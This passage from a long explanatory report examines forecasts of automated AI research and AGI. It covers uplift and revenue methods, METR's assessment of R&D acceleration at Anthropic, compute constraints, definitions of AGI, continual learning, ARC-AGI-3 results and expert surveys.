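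The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later. Taken literally, these answers imply a doubling time of two months. The second model was unusually strong for its date, and correcting for that gives about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months because other researchers he respects thought uplift was growing more slowly.

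The estimate of present uplift is less secure. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in an earlier study, though it thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The formula shows how much each estimate matters:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time (months) | Uplift at AC | Months to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
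| 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

The 32 in the third row is the AI Futures Model's own median for uplift at AC. Replacing 20 with 32 delays the predicted arrival of AC by less than four months, which is why the authors trust this method more than the time horizon method. A wrong estimate of present uplift could shift the prediction by one or two years.

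A reader of the August update questioned whether a large speedup shows that a company could do without its engineers. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, makes the problem clear. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, then

speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

A speedup of 20 means that AI does 95% of the work. If only human engineers can do the other 5%, the company still needs them. The AI Futures Model avoids this by assumption. By default, its curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do levels off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a finite level of capability. The authors defend this choice by arguing that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which is plausible, but they cannot measure the curve's upper limit.

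### Dating it by revenue

The last of the three methods relates the leading AI developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, and the best models have been gaining about 15 points a year. The method then relies on the authors' guess of how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder.

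Suppose this level is $1 trillion a year and a company now earns $50 billion. At sixfold annual growth, within the authors' range of five to seven, it would reach $1 trillion in 20 months. At tenfold growth, it would take under 16 months. If the level were $10 trillion instead, reaching it at sixfold growth would take almost three years.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year, made up a rising share of the total, while OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year.

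Kokotajlo's estimates gave similar dates for AC under all three methods. He took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a weak one, since the same person chose all the inputs, and the authors acknowledge that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. Their medians still differed from one another by more than two years:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
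|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the August forecast, chose January 2029. Kokotajlo's median is earlier than the simple calculation's date of May 2028 because, in the full model, uplift grows faster as AC approaches. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive after October 2070.

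### Assumptions the authors spelled out later

The AI Futures Project's dates are for a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down. The project clarified this in August 2026. Until then, this was unclear to readers. The supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the authors had been assuming that they did not.

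In the same update, Lifland said the model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. The model has no separate term for a shortage of good training tasks, which some developers may already face. Lifland guessed that modeling data separately would make his forecast a little later, especially if developers cannot rely fully on synthetic data.

Halstead worried that uplift could level off before AC if AI's judgment or motives improve more slowly than its technical skill, because a company cannot replace its engineers with AI it doesn't trust. For this and other reasons he cut the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

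The authors also found that the feedback loop in the December version left out the time it takes to train a model with a better algorithm, which has no effect until then. Including this delay made very fast progress after AC less likely. The model still leaves out AI that designs chips or helps to manufacture them, which may have made the forecast too slow.

The accuracy of *AI 2027*, the authors' earlier scenario, is disputed. In August they estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Earlier in the year, when their estimate was 65%, Second Thoughts objected that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since risen above the prediction. Uplift is the more relevant measure for a forecast that depends on AI speeding up research.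 The authors acknowledged in August that uplift was still well behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later, evidence from inside Anthropic led the forecasters to revise their prediction again. The company let METR examine internal data for 11 weeks and interview about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

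The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This result depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise steady progress.

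METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. People still directed the work, and as METR understood it, AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real gains, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment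 of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details could show others how to go faster, as KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. Those using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. The employees' estimates are also closer to a doubling of progress than they seem, because research needs compute as well as labor. In Kwa's smaller model, research output is proportional to labor raised to a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so 12 times the labor would make research 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast.

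Kwa (2026) also tried to infer productivity from the amount of code Anthropic writes. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that, if the new code was as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

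On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had assessed its own risks in that earlier report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The November forecast

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated METR's findings into the terms of the AI Futures Model. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The 1.7 estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

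All the authors now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Lifland's median for SAR had been about 2030. They reached the new dates in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
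| Extending the growth in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only runs of the AI Futures Model with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four rows leave out any further speedup from automation, so the authors think they may be too slow. All of them draw on information about Anthropic, so an error in the company's figures or in METR's reading of them would affect several rows at once.

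The earliest date, February 2027, needs the most caution. Selecting runs with an acceleration of exactly 1.7 treats that figure as known, although METR's own range was wide. A forecaster who had thought such an acceleration very unlikely should suspect that part of it is measurement error. The selected runs also tend to show AI's contribution growing very quickly. Keeping only those in which that contribution had already reached 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecast later.

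METR assessed only Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher that could advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI is describing its own aims, so its statement supports the forecast much less than a measurement would.

Some early evidence exists on research taste, which the second stage of the AI Futures Model depends on. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched the taste of expert humans on tasks with checkable results. P-Zero's work also led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. But a SAR would have to replace the world's best researchers, and the answers to a company's most important research questions may be much harder to check.

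### A simpler model

Kwa built his alternative in February 2026 because he thought the AI Futures Model was too complex and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizon. His model has eight parameters and treats coding and research taste as one kind of work. People do all the tasks that AI cannot, and the speedup follows Amdahl's law, so automating 50% of the work doubles research labor and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The share of automated work rises along an S-shaped curve that never reaches 100%.

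The model's pace depends on how much effective compute must grow to automate more tasks. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At the geometric mean of that range, going from 50% to 99% takes about 490,000 times as much. He estimated that in early 2026 algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, the 490,000-fold increase would take about five years. In the full simulation, where automation speeds up research but compute growth slows after 2029, the median date for 99% automation is 2032.

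Kwa's disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore mostly about speed. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. His model did not predict the evidence of November 2026 either. He had assumed that AI was doing 25% to 50% of research work in January. Even at the top of his range for the value of labor, labor would have to grow about 4.5-fold to make research 1.7 times as fast on its own, which means automating 78% of the work.

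### Whether compute limits the research

The idea that AI researchers could produce an intelligence explosion assumes that researchers are what progress lacks. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed instead that it depends on compute for experiments. They used Jones's equation with compute as the only research effort. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithmic efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if compute does too. They derived that time horizon grows in proportion to compute:

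growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

The constant c comes from past data. If compute grows half as fast, time horizon also grows half as fast, because slower growth in compute slows the discovery of better algorithms too.

Whitfill and his co-authors tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly similar rate in both families, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, they project that AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years.

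This projection cannot show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, because leaving research labor out of the equation rules one out from the start. METR's findings are some evidence against that assumption, since Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. But compute for experiments, the most important input in the theory behind the projection, may still have grown faster. Better research taste might also get around the compute limit, since an AI that chooses its experiments well makes more progress with the same chips. A fourfold gain, the estimated gap between the best researchers and the median one, would equal almost a year and a half of growth in compute at the rate Kwa assumed. Larger gains would require AI to have better taste than the best researchers, and nobody knows how much better it could be.

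METR looked for shortages at Anthropic, including of compute for experiments, that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of significant ones. It had little confidence in this finding because its view had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that timelines should be shorter but thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He is cautious because past observations are noisy, and a small error in the rate of acceleration can greatly shift the date of a milestone.

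### Deliberate slowdown as a condition

The November forecasts apply only if nobody substantially slows AI down. A reader who wants the overall chance of SAR has to estimate the chance of a slowdown separately. For example, if SAR had a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there were a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into a later year, the overall chance for 2027 would be 45%.

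The forecast itself could make a slowdown more likely. It calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, arguing that companies are not on track to make a SAR safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Support may not be enough. According to a joint statement that Clark reprinted in his newsletter, every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow all the leading developers together.

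METR was still working inside Anthropic when Amodei made his appeal, and it estimated that in October the company's models were still improving about twice as fast as they had before. A public appeal alone therefore gives forecasters little reason to expect a slowdown. Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and KSL reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. These evaluators could help companies check whether rivals were keeping to an agreed pace.

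A government that wanted to slow AI down would probably restrict compute, which is easier to count and control than the use of AI inside a company. Since August the AI Futures Model has explicitly simulated the leading company's training runs, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute. How long such a policy would delay AI depends on who is right in the dispute over experiments. If Whitfill and his co-authors are right, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizon. The delay would be much shorter if AI can make up for missing chips by choosing better experiments.

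## Abilities that current models may still lack

The AI Futures Project assumes that automated researchers will discover whatever else AGI requires. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to list these possible requirements. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's, and divide that thinking into ten abilities. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and his co-authors include the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models.

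The definition covers only mental abilities, so a system can qualify without being cheap, having a body or earning money. But a full score requires every ability on the list, including some that few jobs need, such as keeping a musical beat.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to a century of test results. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on others, those tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

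According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Each of their ten abilities counts for 10% of the score. They divide each ability into smaller parts. For example, mathematical ability consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus at 2% each. A grader decides whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to inflate by training on a fixed set of questions, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

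| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
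| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores for only these two models. Other tests have measured newer models' reasoning and vision, but those results can't be converted into a total on this scale.

A theory of how people differ may also be a poor guide to what machines lack. Almost anyone who can do calculus can count the mugs in a photograph, so people designing a test for adults have little reason to check both. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* argues that language models lack something most people have, although it is hard to say what. Its example is a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you it looks awful. If the missing quality is not among the ten abilities, a system could score 100% without it.

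### What an average hides

GPT-5's score of 57% may overstate how close it was to AGI, because an average lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a kind of amnesia would still severely limit what it could do. They recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

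Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed an average that penalizes imbalance:

M(p) = (average of sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score for each ability, and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. When p is −1, low scores reduce the result even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. The first version of *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a total of 58%.

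The 24% is sensitive to how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one hundredth would give 39%. The measure is more useful for showing which improvement matters most. Raising GPT-5's score for storing memories from zero to 30% of full marks would add only three points to the ordinary average but raise the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

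No formula can determine whether a missing ability blocks everything else, because that depends on what the system is for and whether other abilities can substitute for the missing one. For example, a system that automates AI research has little need to judge music. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that AI able to do all AI research without human help could arrive before or after AGI.

### Continual learning

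Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience. A typical language model's parameters stop changing when training ends. After that, it can use new information only while that information is in its context, the text it is processing. An employee with the same limitation would arrive each morning knowing nothing about the job except what was in their notes.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) estimated how large an advance each missing ability requires. They thought ordinary research and engineering would probably be enough for everything except continual learning, which needs a breakthrough. They compared the likely size of this breakthrough to that of OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024, and thought one as large as the pretrained Transformer was probably unnecessary. Adam Khoja, who is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50%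 chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half the marks for storing memories even if it had full marks for everything else.

Developers can already work around the problem by giving a model a very long context, or by letting it save documents and search them later. Hendrycks and his co-authors call these "capability contortions", because a strength in one area disguises a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts are expensive and won't work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

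Experiments with such substitutes have had mixed results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on long tasks with and without an added memory tool. The tool helped none of them, and the paper counts six as worse off, although two of those lost only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the ten was among the leading models of late 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a stronger model benefited greatly from better memory in a test using unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and up to 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. The test involved memory within one game, so it doesn't show that a model can learn a job over several months.

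Dario Amodei of Anthropic doubts that continual learning is a necessary condition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has long considered it a major obstacle, pressed him on this in February 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei expects in-context learning to fall between human short-term and long-term learning. Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Patel asked why companies build so many practice environments if models can learn on the fly. Mowshowitz answers that training in those environments works and learning on the fly does not. He adds that a company would lose whatever a model had learned on the job when it replaced the model a couple of months later.

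A direct test of continual learning would give a model an unfamiliar job for several weeks and compare its improvement with that of a new employee. The test would need a rule on whether the model may use notes. Hendrycks and his co-authors ask, for example, what was on a grocery list the user mentioned earlier, and a chatbot could answer such questions by searching saved conversations. If a model with good notes improved as much as the employee did, it would meet the continual learning condition for most practical purposes, even if its parameters never changed.

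### World models, experience and efficient learning

Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, argues that AI needs a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict what will happen next and what its own actions will cause. He doubts that a system trained mainly to predict text will acquire a good one. Khoja and Hiscott describe a relevant test, Meta's IntPhys 2, in which a model is shown a video and must judge whether the events are physically possible. In 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if ordinary engineering greatly improved the scores.

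An AI would have the ability LeCun describes if it could judge new kinds of physical events as well as people can and use its predictions to act. That would not settle whether LeCun was right that a new method is needed. If a larger language model met this standard, a world model would have been necessary, but building one would not have required a new method.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn mostly by imitating what people have written, whereas people and animals learn by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which partly answers his objection, but this training takes place before release, on tasks that developers have chosen and can score. A system would meet Sutton's condition if it could start a job nobody had prepared it for and keep improving from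 the results of its own actions. This is stricter than the test for continual learning, which a model could pass by remembering what its colleagues told it.

Current models may still lack the human ability to learn new skills efficiently, which researcher François Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, tries to measure. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its ARC-AGI-3 test, a system plays unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize first had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, it compares the number of actions a system needs with the median among the people who completed that level.

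In April 2026, Chollet said that the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 and that rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% about three months after GPT-5.5 came out, and Alberto Romero noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that AI would solve the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. GPT-6 Astra solved it in September, using the software that preserves its reasoning. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

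ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, which the real world often lacks. It is now considering how to test AI for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

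The result is strong evidence that existing designs can learn some new things very efficiently, but weaker evidence that they meet Chollet's full definition, which covers any skill a person can learn. The test counts only actions taken within the game, so it leaves out Astra's training, during which the model processed far more text and images than anyone could in a lifetime. Developers can also train models on similar games once they know the format.

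Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, noted that when Astra plays, it writes compact notes in its own code-like notation, recording where objects are and how they interact. Marcus had argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models of this kind, and felt vindicated. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

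### What the 76% were asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of the field. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. People often cite this as evidence that AGI needs a new idea or is far away.

The wording doesn't strongly support either conclusion. It leaves unclear which methods count as current. In early 2025, one respondent might have included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, while another might have considered only larger models trained on more text. "Scaling up" could mean using more compute with the same algorithms, or it could include the improvements developers make every year. The statement also gives no threshold for AGI, and respondents who imagined a robot that can do any job would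 have been more doubtful than those who imagined a capable remote worker.

The statement also doesn't specify a date. Khoja thinks continual learning needs a breakthrough, so he could have agreed with the 76% and still given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. The survey shows that most respondents doubted scaling would be enough, but it didn't measure how long they expected the remaining advances to take.

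### AI mathematics and Patel's change of mind

AI progressed much faster in mathematics in 2026 than most forecasters had expected. In September an internal OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified the proof, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). By late November the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had also been proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

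Hendrycks's scale measures only whether AI can do what a well-educated adult can. The proofs cannot raise a model's total on it, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. But they are evidence against the idea that current methods can only rearrange what people already know.

Success in mathematics is limited evidence that AI has every ability AGI requires. In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected the medal to be another benchmark. In their June 2026 conversation, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right, and asked whether AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. Three months later AI had solved one, but in November Epoch AI tried six leading models on its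 staff's real work, and none met the standard for an employee.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, see a growing gap between how models perform on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, and how they perform on open-ended ones.

Patel nevertheless changed his forecast on November 13, 2026, in an essay called *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI is a couple of years, and possibly only a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers, as Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by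 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

Patel's new forecast can still be right even if continual learning has been important all along. If AI can do research as well as the best people, it may find a method for continual learning itself. The forecast would then depend on AI becoming good enough at research to find that method, rather than on people finding it first.

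The argument depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Researchers can quickly check whether a new training recipe lowers the loss on a small model, but checking whether a method lets a model learn a job over six months takes about six months, unless somebody finds a reliable shortcut. AI that can test thousands of ideas a day would therefore have less of an advantage in research on continual learning than in proving theorems.

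### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for failures on questions that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, they wrote 544 such questions, in groups of four closely related versions. One example is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models.

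The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also measured whether a model was right every time, across repeated attempts and related versions, and on this measure the five averaged 85.8%. Part of the drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Reliability matters for longer tasks because the chance of an error grows with each step in the same way. If each step depends on reading a screen correctly, and the model misreads one screen in 33, it will probably make a mistake within 25 steps.

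Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text, which suggests that they often reason correctly about something they have misperceived. Khoja and Hiscott had found the same pattern a year earlier on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made up of visual puzzles. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a verbal description of the puzzle instead of the image.

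*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models have consistent weaknesses on a larger set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer. The questions cover seven kinds of task, including reading text in images and following moving objects.

These failures look like unreliability rather than a complete lack of ability. The top five models in *Humanity's First Exam* could solve every group of questions when they had several attempts. The exam also includes only questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so its error rates overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Khoja and Hiscott's own figures suggest that vision is improving without a new idea. OpenAI's models went from 43.8% to 70.8% on part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, between May 2024 and August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%.

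Perception is plausibly necessary for AGI, and present methods may be able to achieve it. Forecasters can track it with repeated tests, so it is much easier to assess than continual learning.

### Why a missing idea is hard to date

Forecasters can count chips and extend the trend, but they have no similar way to measure progress toward a new idea, and researchers who are close to one may not know it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the 60% they gave to new algorithms on a comparison with earlier AI projects, and Khoja compared continual learning with past breakthroughs. Khoja's figures imply that if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, it has a 60% chance of arriving in the next two years. Davidson's formula instead lowers the yearly chance as more years pass without AGI. A rising chance makes sense if growing investment matters more than the evidence from past failures, but nobody has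 a good way to measure either.

Even after someone has the right idea, others may not recognize it. In his introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system made less accurate predictions than the model it eventually replaced. Scientists kept working on it for reasons that nobody can fully explain, let alone turn into a training signal for AI. Ideas in AI can be equally hard to judge at first. Gundlach and his co-authors found that the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, so a small experiment would have made it look like a modest improvement.

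Marcus complains that secrecy leaves outsiders knowing little about how Astra works. Astra may be a larger version of familiar methods, or OpenAI may have found something new that explains the jump on ARC-AGI-3. So people who think AGI requires a new idea and people who think scaling is enough could each claim the result as support.

Tests are of limited help in identifying missing abilities because models soon reach the top scores. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years of release. They reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 in about six months. When a model passes a test that its designers thought required a missing ability, either the model has the ability or the test did not require it, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

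A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by naming tasks instead of ideas. According to AGI Society, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten very different tasks and specified that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Observers could check whether one system had done eight of them without needing to know whether it used a new idea.

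## What surveyed experts were asked and what they left open

Unlike Marcus and Brundage, people who survey experts about AGI rarely name specific tasks. They usually describe a future system in a sentence or two and ask when it will exist. Respondents have to fill in everything else themselves, including what must happen first. Changes in wording have moved their answers by decades.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those invited took part, and only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive.

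### Every task and every occupation

Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), which exists when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both groups had to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

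Both definitions cover physical work, so they require capable robots. They also require machines to cost less than people, but they don't require anyone to use the machines.

In its full HLMI question, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war or a pandemic would presumably count as a disruption, but respondents had to decide for themselves whether a law against training larger models would.

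Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. These are the years in which the average reached 10% and 50% in the three surveys that used these questions:

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
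| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In 2023 the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart. That gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, so on a literal reading FAOL cannot arrive after HLMI. Respondents also expected machines to be able to replace surgeons and AI researchers only after HLMI, although HLMI would already include everything those people do.

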